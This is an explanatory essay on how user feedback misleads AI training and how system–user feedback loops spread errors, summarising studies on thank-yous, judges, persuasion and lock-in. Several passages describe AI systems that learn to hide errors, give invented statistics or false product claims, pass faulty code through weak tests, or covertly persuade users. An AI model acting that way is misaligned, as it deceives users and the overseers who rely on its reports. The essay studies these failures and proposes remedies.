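A reaction can't carry information that the user doesn't have. Suppose customers see the same message whether or not the cancellation went through, and 70% of them say thank you in either case. By Bayes' rule, a thank-you then multiplies the odds of success by 0.7/0.7 = 1, which leaves them unchanged. If 20% of attempted cancellations go through, then 20% of those followed by a thank-you do too, however many thank-yous the system collects. A better program for reading reactions could work out more exactly what customers believed, but not whether their cancellations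 went through.

Users know better than anyone else what they meant and whether a reply suits them. A shopper who replies "I said size 9" is almost certainly right, because the shopper chose the size and can read the order. But users often can't tell whether a claim is true or whether the assistant really did the work.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what preference training does when people see only part of what happened. In their main example, a user compares two failed attempts to install software but sees only the logs, and in one attempt the assistant hides the error message. A clean log could mean that the assistant left the system alone or that it hid a failure. Suppose the user values a failed installation at −5 and an untouched system at 0, and thinks a clean log has an 80% chance of meaning an untouched system. The clean log then looks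 worth −1 on average, and the log with the error −5. Under the standard model of preferences, the user picks the clean log with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98%, so training rewards the assistant for hiding the error.

They prove that if such training leads to worse behaviour than the user would really want, the assistant will make users overrate its work, make the work worse in some real way to create a good impression, or both. For instance, it might fill the log with needless detail to impress users. Developers who know exactly what users see and how they interpret it can sometimes correct for this. In other cases, different goals would produce identical feedback, so collecting more would not show which goal is right.

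Users also don't write down everything they think about an answer. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether programs could detect a user's dissatisfaction with a reply from the user's next message. They used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. On a measure of precision where random guessing scores 17.8%, the best programs scored about 33% and GPT-5.1 scored about 26%. The dataset is small, but the results suggest that dissatisfied users often show little sign of it in their next message.

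Even users who suspect an error may not penalise it. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals, and not simply because they couldn't tell the inventions from genuine information. They seem to have valued getting a definite answer. A thumbs-up on such an answer shows that the user was satisfied, and a developer would be wrong to read it as a judgment that the answer was accurate.

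### Training on the day's work

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested what happens when a system keeps learning from such reactions. A small language model worked on 30 tasks a day, and every night the program trained it further on the attempts a judge had accepted. Kongsilp did 127 runs, called "lives", all with simulated users, and some lasted a simulated year.

Most lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model receives a request, searches for a product and buys it. In the first comparison, Kongsilp deliberately varied only the judge and ran five lives of 14 days with each one. The table shows the average score out of 100 on shopping tasks that the model never trained on. One of the self-judging lives crashed early and isn't included.

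| Judge | Basis for accepting an attempt | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score for the purchase | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The user's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| Self-judgement | The model's review of its own steps | 27 |
| Self-judgement with feedback | The same review plus the user's words | 23 |
| None | No training at all | 14 |

Using the true-outcome judge is like training on answers that a program can check. The stated verdict never counted a failure as a success, because this simulated user knew the outcome and said "perfect" only after a fully correct purchase. But it produced at most seven lessons per life. Three of the five lives that used the stated verdict did nearly as well as those with the true outcome, and the other two hardly improved.

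Models that judged themselves learned quickly and then got worse. Those that didn't see the user's words averaged 55 on day 7 and half that a week later. In a separate experiment, five self-judging models that also saw the user's words ran for a year. They peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5, while a single model trained on true outcomes ended at 61.

The models learned a fairly basic skill, which was to buy something at all. Before training, they bought something on only 19% of the test tasks. After two weeks of training on the true outcome, they did so on 99%, but the average quality of a purchase hardly changed. When a life "collapsed", the model had mostly stopped buying anything. The results may therefore not carry over to subtler skills.

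### Polite users and failed purchases

Instead of having the shopping model judge itself, Kongsilp used a separate small model to judge it from the user's reaction. The small model was given the request, the user's next move (such as repeating the request or leaving) and the user's words, but not what the shopping model had done. The small model stayed fixed throughout a life, so the shopping model could not change how strictly it was judged.

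The first version did reasonably well with users who reacted plainly, averaging 40 after two weeks. Kongsilp then introduced more realistic users. Some complained, some moved on without comment, and some gave up politely. One shopper asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The shopper replied "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The second version of the reader gave this the top score, and the failed attempt became a lesson.

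Three of the five lives with this reader collapsed after the first night, when each had learned from one to three polite give-ups. They scored 0–3 the next day and never recovered. The other two reached 55 and 57, close to the 62 reached by models trained on true outcomes.

The third version of the reader first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and only then whether it was good or bad. Thanks for the effort, sarcasm, silence and "I guess that'll do" no longer counted as verdicts. After two weeks, four of the five lives with this reader stood at 53–60, compared with 63 for the true outcome. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up.

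The four good lives then declined to 36–44 by day 30 and 9–22 by day 60, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. Kongsilp doesn't know why. These lives had only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the true outcome, but the first reader's models had learned from even fewer and mostly kept their gains for two weeks. Giving the true-outcome judge only two lessons a day would test whether having so few lessons caused the decline.

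This test also somewhat favoured the third reader. Kongsilp built that reader after seeing the second one fail, and its labelling guide included an example almost identical to the loafer shopper's reply.

### Customers who can't see the result

In the shop, the simulated users always knew whether the purchase was right. To see what happens when they don't, Kongsilp moved the third reader to τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service test in which the assistant changes bookings, orders and phone plans. The customers see the conversation but not the database that determines whether the assistant succeeded.

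The reader interpreted these customers' replies correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures that the customers had thanked the assistant for. In one case, the assistant failed to cancel all of a customer's upcoming flights as requested, and the customer replied that everything was perfect. Interpreting the reply more accurately could not have fixed this, because the customer really was satisfied.

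Before any training, approval was good evidence of success in retail tasks but evidence of failure in airline tasks, the two kinds of task that the models would practise. The reader found approval after 50% of successful retail tasks and 6% of failed ones. For airline tasks, it found approval after 6% of successes and 30% of failures. If a quarter of airline tasks succeed, the odds of success are 1 to 3, and approval multiplies them by 0.06/0.30 = 0.2, which gives 1 to 15. Only about 6% of the approved attempts are then successes. One likely reason is that some airline requests break the rules and the assistant ought to refuse them, which rarely pleases the customer.

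After 30 days of learning from users' reactions, Kongsilp's larger model fell from 23% to 4% across all test tasks. The false lessons can't explain the whole decline, because the same model also fell to 13% when it learned only from true successes. About three quarters of those successes came from airline tasks, and the model's other skills got worse. On airline tasks alone, learning from true outcomes raised its score from 28% to 35%, while learning from reactions lowered it from 25% to 2%. The smaller model lost less from reactions, probably because it learned little. These are rough estimates, because there were only three lives per condition and no untrained model for comparison.

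Across 97 of the two-week shopping lives, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Part of this is circular, since a model that has stopped buying has mostly failures to learn from. Leaving out the lives judged by true outcomes also weakens the correlation to −0.61.

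The first night is better evidence, because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 shopping lives that used a reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended at 0–3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it never learned anything. The models had at most six lessons that night, so a single failure could weigh heavily. It would be half of the training if there were two lessons, compared with 5% if there were 20.

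### When feedback fixes the answer

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reach a much more favourable conclusion about feedback. They took good responses to 500 difficult prompts, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and had a large model plant four kinds of error in them. One kind left out something crucial, so that, for example, a database command to delete inactive users became a command to delete all users. The same model wrote short complaints like those a user might send. The large model and a small one then each revised every faulty response, both with and without the complaint.

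They also took 1,000 complaints from real conversations. The table shows how often the revision fixed the problem, according to an AI judge that was told what the complaint was.

| Responses | Model | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Large | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors | Small | 49% | 81% |
| Real conversations | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Small | 26% | 53% |

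Even minimal feedback helped. With planted errors, a complaint that the response was wrong, with no further detail, raised the small model's rate by about 10 percentage points.

AI judges often missed these improvements when they compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. When only the large model's revision with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision in 55% of cases with planted errors and only 34% of cases from real conversations. Revisions without feedback more often improved the style, which may have swayed the judge. The judge also did worse on problems that a strong model could not fix without help, so the users had supplied something the models didn't have. Earlier research that used AI judges may therefore have underestimated the value of feedback.

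Both sets of results can be right, because the two studies used different user reactions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues discarded all positive feedback and kept complaints, whereas Kongsilp's models learned mostly from approval. Users generally have to notice an error to complain about it, but they may say thank you for a wrong answer because they noticed nothing wrong. Suppose that half of all tasks fail, and that users complain about 5% of successes and every failure they can see.

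| Failures that users can see | Complaints that follow a failure | Other reactions that follow a success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 91% | 66% |
| 10% | 67% | 51% |

When users can see only a tenth of the failures, a complaint is still useful evidence of a failure, but the lack of one is almost no evidence of a success. Missing complaints are even less reassuring with a weak assistant. If 80% of tasks fail and users still see only a tenth of the failures, just 21% of the reactions without a complaint follow a success.

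A complaint can contain the correction, as in "I said size 9", while a thank-you only endorses what the assistant did. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used each complaint to revise one response, so a mistaken complaint could spoil only that response. They expect feedback to help in training too, but did not test this.

The results with planted errors show how useful feedback is when the user knows what is wrong, because the model that wrote the complaints had planted the errors itself. They don't show how often users know. The real conversations come closer to measuring that, but the judge mainly checked whether the revision did what the user asked. If a user had wrongly insisted that rabbits are rodents, a revision that agreed could have counted as a success. The judge's verdicts on real conversations also matched a human annotator's only weakly, with an agreement score of 0.24 on a scale where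 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for planted errors.

### Answers that convince evaluators

If people approve answers they can't check, training may make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word pieces), or ten minutes to judge a computer program. They earned more for correct judgements.

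After preference training, evaluators' approval of the models' answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across three experiments, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% and from 47% to 70% in the two reading experiments, and from 30% to 48% in the programming experiment. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations, and wrote faulty programs that passed the few tests evaluators tried.

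A partial replication by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, has since weakened this evidence. They found that the training code had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the examples lacked the information needed to determine the answer. The reward model had not seen the passages, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it.

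They repeated one of the reading experiments with a newer model and gave both that model and the reward model the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but went back to the truncated text, accuracy stayed close to guessing, although it didn't fall as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluations, the other reading experiment or the programming experiment, where the code had also truncated about a third of the prompts. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information by design, because real evaluators often can't check everything.

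The original figures are therefore poor evidence about ordinary preference training, and Chandna and colleagues think they are probably much too high. But the contrast between the full and shortened texts supports the argument about what feedback can contain, because the reward greatly improved accuracy when the reward model could check the answer against the passage and hardly improved it otherwise.

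### What designers can do

The simplest precaution is to learn nothing from an unclear reaction. Kongsilp compared the second and third readers on the same recorded reactions. The second took 70% of plain acceptances as approval, but also 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints. For the third, the figures were 59% and 1.0%. Suppose a day's reactions include 30 acceptances of good work and 70 give-ups or polite complaints. The second reader would pass on 21 good lessons and about 11 bad ones, while the third would pass on about 18 good lessons and fewer than one bad one. Avoiding ten bad lessons is worth losing three good ones, although the slow decline of Kongsilp's models suggests that a system can also have too few lessons.

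Abstaining doesn't help when a user sincerely thanks the system but couldn't see the result. In that case, a developer has to record what the user could check and ignore approval of anything else.

Another option is to ask users again once they know how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping chatbot, one on ratings given straight after the conversation and the other on ratings given after a simulation had revealed whether the purchase met the customer's needs. A language model supplied these ratings. Then 200 people tried the chatbots and rated them on a five-point scale, both before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable.

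| Chatbot trained on | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Buyers' regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, although one led to far more regret. In one example, that chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did. A false claim like this can raise an immediate rating, but it can't change what the customer finds out later, so it doesn't improve the later rating.

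Later ratings have the same gap as the triage program's results, because people who bought nothing never found out whether they had missed a good purchase. Users never see some outcomes. For example, a person can believe all their life that rabbits are rodents without anything going wrong. Kongsilp suggests also learning from later actions, such as returning a product or cancelling an order, because politeness affects actions less than words. However, a customer may return a product only because they changed their mind.

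Designers can also give users more information to judge an answer by. If the airline's own software displayed the customer's remaining bookings beside the assistant's reply, the customer would see that the flight was still booked and could object. Both thanks and complaints would then be better evidence of whether the cancellation had worked.

The evidence should come from somewhere the assistant can't alter. Wen and colleagues' evaluators found invented statistics persuasive, and an assistant that earns approval for showing evidence may learn to produce whatever looks impressive. A program can check whether a quotation appears in the source, but it can't easily tell whether the assistant left out a passage that contradicts the quotation. A link to the full source lets users look for such a passage if they have time. For the question about rabbits, a short entry from a zoology reference would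 be enough, and a player who had always thought rabbits were rodents could read it before answering.

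## What happens when the system's answers influence its users

If a player believes the list of contradictions 20Q shows at the end of a game and calls a rabbit a rodent in the next one, the program has helped produce the evidence it learns from. This is a *feedback loop*, a cycle in which a system's output influences users, whose answers then train the system.

### How much copying keeps a false answer in place

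A small calculation gives an idea of how strong the influence has to be. It is an illustration, not a model of any real system. Suppose that a share s of users repeat whatever answer the system displays, and that everyone else is right with probability p. If the displayed answer is false, the overall share of correct answers is (1 − s)p, so the false answer keeps its majority when

(1 − s)p < 1/2, or s > 1 − 1/(2p).

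With p = 0.7, the false answer persists if more than about 29% of users copy it. Below that, the system corrects itself. The threshold is the same for users who lie deliberately, because copying a false answer does as much damage as inventing one.

Copying slows correction even below the threshold. Suppose a capped 20Q cell has reached 127 in favour of the wrong answer. With p = 0.7 and no copying, players bring it back to zero in about 80 games on average. If 20% of them copy the displayed answer, the share of correct answers drops from 70% to 56%, and the same correction takes about 265 games.

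Copying can also preserve a correct answer. If only 40% of players know that rabbits aren't rodents, a correct displayed answer keeps its majority when s, the share of players who copy it, is above about 17%, because s + (1 − s) × 0.4 is then more than one half. If a developer entered the zoologist's answer, it could therefore survive the popular misconception.

### Early votes on songs and comments

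In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested how other people's choices affect a group's verdict. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second, larger group into eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

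In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among the people who chose independently. Different songs became hits in different worlds. The best songs, judged by the independent choices, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In one experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and in another, the influenced participants saw them ranked by downloads. Ranking made success more unequal and less predictable.

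Musical taste has no correct answers, so the experiment couldn't show a group settling on a falsehood, but the same mechanism can also affect questions of fact. Suppose a system displays whichever answer is ahead, 40% of users copy it, and the others are right 70% of the time. At a tie, the system displays nothing and everyone answers independently. A one-vote lead for the truth later disappears with probability 0.18/0.82 = 22%, and a one-vote lead for the falsehood with probability 0.42/0.58 = 72%. Each tie therefore leads to a permanent lead for the truth with probability 0.7 × 0.78 = 0.55, and for the falsehood with probability 0.3 × 0.28 = 0.08. Otherwise, the vote returns to a tie and the process starts again. The falsehood ends up permanently ahead in about 13% of histories because of a few unlucky early answers. If only 20% of users copied, every false lead would eventually disappear.

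Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, measured the effect of early votes on a social news site they could not name. According to MIT News, they randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. Gizmodo reported that they did this by setting a comment's first vote. A positive first vote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25%. A negative first vote had no such lasting effect, because users corrected it.

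The 32% is a relative increase. If 5% of readers would otherwise have voted for a comment, 6.6% would do so after a positive first vote. That is far less influence than the 40% copying in the calculation above, but it still changed the final ratings. The asymmetry also matters for a system that displays approval, because users may add to an undeserved thumbs-up but oppose an undeserved thumbs-down. But comments have no correct answers to check votes against either, and readers may be more willing to defend an unfairly criticised comment than to check an unfairly praised fact.

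Correction can speed up once it begins. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how people who resist the popular choice and pick the better one give others a reason to do the same. In the copying calculation, s would then fall as the false answer's lead shrinks, so the threshold is probably less sharp in practice than in the formula.

False popularity information can also make a whole market work less well. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), it weakened the link between songs' appeal and their popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

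### Learning a program's bias

The song and comment experiments measured how people influence one another. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied influence that passes from one group of people to the next through a trained program. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. They then trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

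The program amplified the bias because the answers were noisy. If nothing in the faces helps predict the labels, and 53% of the labels are "more sad", a program gets the most labels right by choosing "more sad" every time. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the program on random labels with the same 53% majority, and it called every set "more sad". When they trained it on accurate labels with 3% switched, its bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

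Another 50 people then worked with the biased program. For each set of faces, they gave their own answer, saw the program's answer and decided whether to change theirs. When the program disagreed, they switched 33% of the time. Their first answers also changed, even though they gave these before seeing the program's. The share of "more sad" first answers rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. People who worked with human partners switched in only 11% of disagreements and didn't become more biased.

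Part of the effect came from the label "AI". When the researchers presented the same program as another person, the share of "more sad" answers reached only 55%. People may therefore accept a program's answers with less support than they would need from a stranger.

Accurate programs had the opposite effect. In a separate task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their estimates by about 2. Relative to how far each algorithm could move them, the two had equal influence, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. People may therefore fail to notice when they need to discount a system's answers.

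The researchers found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. When asked who was most likely to be a financial manager, participants picked a white man 32% of the time before seeing such pictures and 38% of the time afterwards.

These experiments show that bias can pass from people to a program and from a program to people. They don't show what happens over many cycles, because Glickman and Sharot never retrained the program on the answers it had influenced. Participants who worked alone also became less biased with practice, so the program's influence would build up only if it outlasted that correction.

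### The lock-in model

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study the repeated cycle mathematically. They are concerned with *lock-in*, a state in which a belief has become so dominant in a group that contrary evidence no longer shifts it. Their model has one AI and N − 1 users who are all trying to estimate the same number, such as the weight of an ox. At each step:

1. Each user makes a new, independent measurement and adds it to a private average.
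2. The AI combines the users' current beliefs into its own.
3. Each user combines their private average with the AI's belief from the step before.

Every belief has a weight, which is the amount of evidence that seems to support it. The AI multiplies the weight of each user's belief by λ₁, its trust in users, and users multiply the weight of the AI's belief by λ₂, their trust in the AI. Both sides mistakenly treat what they hear as new evidence, even though the AI's belief already includes each user's earlier measurements and the users' beliefs already include the AI's earlier output.

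Suppose that the AI's belief contains one measurement's worth of evidence. Each user adds λ₂ of it to their own belief, and the AI then collects λ₁λ₂ from each of the N − 1 users. After one round trip, the original measurement counts as

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

measurements. If this number is above 1, old evidence grows exponentially, while new measurements arrive at a steady rate and soon make no difference. Qiu and colleagues show that the combined beliefs then settle on a value other than the truth. If it is 1 or less, they converge to the truth. The theorem as printed uses the symbol for the users' private averages, but those would converge to the truth in either case, and the proof concerns the combined beliefs.

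With N = 101, there are 100 users, so the threshold is λ₁λ₂ = 0.01. Trust of just over 0.1 on each side is enough for lock-in.

| Trust on each side | (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ | What happens to old evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | It fades after counting about five times |
| 0.10 | 1 | It neither grows nor fades |
| 0.20 | 4 | It counts about a million times after ten round trips |

At 0.09, the users become overconfident, but all their measurements get about the same exaggerated weight, so the average still approaches the truth. In numerical tests with the product at 1.1, just above the threshold, all 15 runs settled on a false value.

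"False" here means only that the value isn't exactly right. Suppose 100 users guess the weight of an ox with the same spread as the Plymouth competitors, about 62 pounds. Even if only their first guesses counted, the average would typically be off by 62/√100, or about 6 pounds, which is a small error. Lock-in is much more harmful when the early guesses share an error. If the first guesses were all 100 pounds too high, later unbiased evidence would never fully remove the error.

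The threshold also depends on how the AI combines people's beliefs. If it averages their evidence instead of adding it up, it gives each of 100 users a trust of 0.01, and the product becomes 100 × 0.01 × λ₂ = λ₂. Lock-in then requires users to trust the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows, so a large N doesn't guarantee lock-in. For an AI that learns from only one user, N − 1 = 1, so the product of the two trusts must exceed 1. A sycophantic assistant could come close to that threshold if its user treats its agreement as independent confirmation.

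### Evidence from simulations and chat logs

To see whether something similar happens with beliefs expressed in words, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, play 100 people with different opinions. The topics came from a debating forum on Reddit and included whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy of the model played an expert who learned its views from the group without the group knowing. Over 200 rounds, initially divided opinions converged near one end of the scale. This happened on all four topics and held across eight runs.

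The simulation shows that such a system can lose its variety of opinion, but the instructions made this more likely. They described the expert as knowledgeable, set each agent's level of trust, and required the agents to take an unambiguous stance. The agents also received no new evidence during the discussion. None of the topics has a single correct answer, so agreement on one opinion doesn't mean the agents came to believe something false. Simulated agents may be much easier to persuade than people.

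Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of a feedback loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. They extracted the ideas in users' messages and focused on those about morality, politics or religion. They measured diversity mainly by how far apart these ideas lay in a large tree of concepts. If new versions of a model learn from users and then influence them, the diversity of users' ideas might start falling faster when a new version arrives.

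By the main measure, messages to GPT-4 became less diverse over time, while messages to GPT-3.5 became more diverse. The trend turned downward at all three version changes the researchers could study, although other measures gave less consistent results for one of those changes. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, the estimated effect of new versions was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two.

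Even a clear fall in diversity would not show that false beliefs were spreading. If users who thought rabbits were rodents learned otherwise, their ideas would become less diverse and more accurate. The study also couldn't rule out other changes on the same dates, and Qiu and colleagues say they aren't sure why the drops occurred. The WildChat results are early evidence that new versions may change what people write about, but they don't show lock-in to false beliefs.

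### How strongly systems persuade people

Recent experiments help show how much chat assistants can influence people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and world championship debaters, among others, in 18,978 conversations. AI was more persuasive, apparently because it could supply more information faster. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, experts who had trained with a coaching tool could match it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 participants that language models were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

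The truth doesn't necessarily have an advantage in these conversations. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,996 Americans who talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The model could substantially raise or lower people's belief in the theory, and people trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. Telling the model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote false theories.

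People may also resist an AI less than they would resist a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but participants who believed they were talking to a person argued back more and changed their minds less. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing. This lower resistance makes users more likely to accept a system's mistakes, and if the system learns from them, it also receives fewer objections that could correct it.

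All these studies set up a persuasive conversation and measured its effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could have the same influence during ordinary use. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who spent four weeks getting used to a custom-built assistant. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

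Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was just large enough to detect, at about a tenth of the open effect.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. The arguments were also brief. But rarity is only part of the explanation, because the estimated effect on people who did encounter the arguments was still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly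 argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not appeared outside them.

The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately afterwards, when it was probably strongest. The effect of the covert arguments was measured in the final survey, but even among people who had an opening for one within the previous day, it was much smaller than the effect of the open conversation.

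The copying calculation can use both figures, at least roughly. The researchers had the chatbot argue against each person's own view, so a 21-point shift corresponds to s = 0.21. A false displayed answer would then keep its majority if fewer than 63% of users would otherwise be right. With a 1-point shift, it would do so only if fewer than 50.5% would otherwise be right. Which figure is more relevant depends on how the subject comes up. Someone who asks an assistant whether rabbits are rodents has already raised the subject, so the shortage of opportunities to bring it up offers no protection. But a short factual answer is not a sustained attempt to persuade, and opinions about basic income may not change in the same way as beliefs about animals.

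### Asking users before showing the answer

The most direct way to prevent copying is to collect users' answers before showing them the system's own. Salganik and colleagues did this with their independent participants, whose choices measured each song's appeal without the influence of download counts. 20Q also asks its questions before it shows any contradictions, which protects the answers in a player's first game.

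However, this doesn't protect later answers. Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered before seeing the program's judgment of that set of faces, and they still learned its bias from earlier sets. A player who saw "rabbits are rodents" last week can repeat it today without seeing it again.

A developer could instead keep a small group of users who never see the system's answers to certain questions. If each person is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority answer from 51 people will be right more than 99% of the time. Comparing the group's answers with everyone else's would also show how much the system influences users. But the method works poorly for questions that users ask because they don't know the answer, and people in the group may have picked up the same error from another system.

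### Discounting feedback the system has influenced

Qiu and colleagues point out that current training methods treat human feedback as a source the AI can't influence. They call for methods that account for this influence but don't supply one. The copying calculation shows what such a method might do.

Suppose that p = 0.7 and s = 0.4, so a false displayed answer would normally survive. If the displayed answer is true, 82% of users agree with it, and if it is false, 58% still do. An agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the answer is true by only about 1.4 (0.82/0.58). A disagreement is more informative, because only users who don't copy the display can disagree. It occurs 42% of the time when the answer is false and 18% of the time when it is true, so it multiplies the odds that the answer is false by about 2.3 (0.42/0.18). One disagreement shifts the log odds as much as about 2.4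 agreements.

If 100 people see a false answer, about 58 agree and 42 disagree. A majority vote keeps the answer, but the weighted count strongly rejects it.

To set the weights, a developer needs to know what share of users copy the displayed answer, and can estimate it by comparing users who saw an answer with users who saw none. In this example, 70% of users who saw no answer are right, compared with 42% of those who saw the false answer, so the share who copy is 1 − 0.42/0.70 = 40%. If the developer wrongly assumes that nobody copies, agreements and disagreements get equal weight and the system keeps the false answer. The method also fails if most independent users are wrong, because then the disagreements come mainly from people with a misconception. Long exposure could cause this, since users who once copied the displayed answer may come to believe it.

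### Bringing in outside evidence

Evidence from outside the loop can correct an error even after users have come to believe it, but only if the system gives that evidence enough weight. Qiu and colleagues' simulated users made new measurements at every step and still ended up with a false belief, because the system counted each new measurement once and the old ones many times.

In the copying example with p = 0.7 and s = 0.4, suppose that a share e of the recorded answers comes from a reliable check. The truth then regains its majority when

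e + (1 − e) × 0.42 > 1/2,

which requires at least 14% of all answers to come from the check. For a popular question with a million answers, that would be an absurd number of lookups. It makes far more sense to let one reliable check override the vote.

Users who have accepted a false answer may then be able to recover as well. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the effect of a model's arguments for a conspiracy theory. If a developer replaced "rodent" with the zoologist's answer and stopped votes from changing it, the players who copy whatever 20Q displays would start to give the right answer too.
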